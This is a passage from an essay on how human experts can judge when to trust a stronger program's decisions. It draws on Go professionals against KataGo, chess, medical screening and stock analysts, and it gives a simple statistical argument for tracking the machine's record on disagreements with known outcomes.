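One verdict also tends to be easier to check than its opposite. A single strong reply proves that a chess move is bad, but proving that it is good means finding an answer to every reply. In medicine, a biopsy can expose a false alarm, but doctors don't biopsy people whose scans the program has cleared.

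The Go experts place the limit of human checking in about the same place. Wu writes that professionals can occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp fights, where one exact sequence decides the result, but that nobody outplays them through better long-term judgement. Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo read such sequences better than KataGo throughout their match. Shin struggled instead to compare two very different positions that each left him about eight points ahead. A professional could therefore reasonably question a program's move in a sharp fight, but should be much slower to question a quiet move.

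Even when experts can't check any single decision, they can compare the machine's record with their own. In the earlier example, the machine would typically be right in 23 of 30 disagreements with known outcomes, and the experts in 7. If the two were equally good, the machine would do at least that well by luck about one time in 400. Since they disagree on 18.5% of questions, collecting 30 disagreements would take about 160 decisions. With a longer record, experts could also find the types of disagreement in which people are usually right, as stock analysts were with small and distressed companies. They could then take over those cases in advance and leave the rest to the machine.
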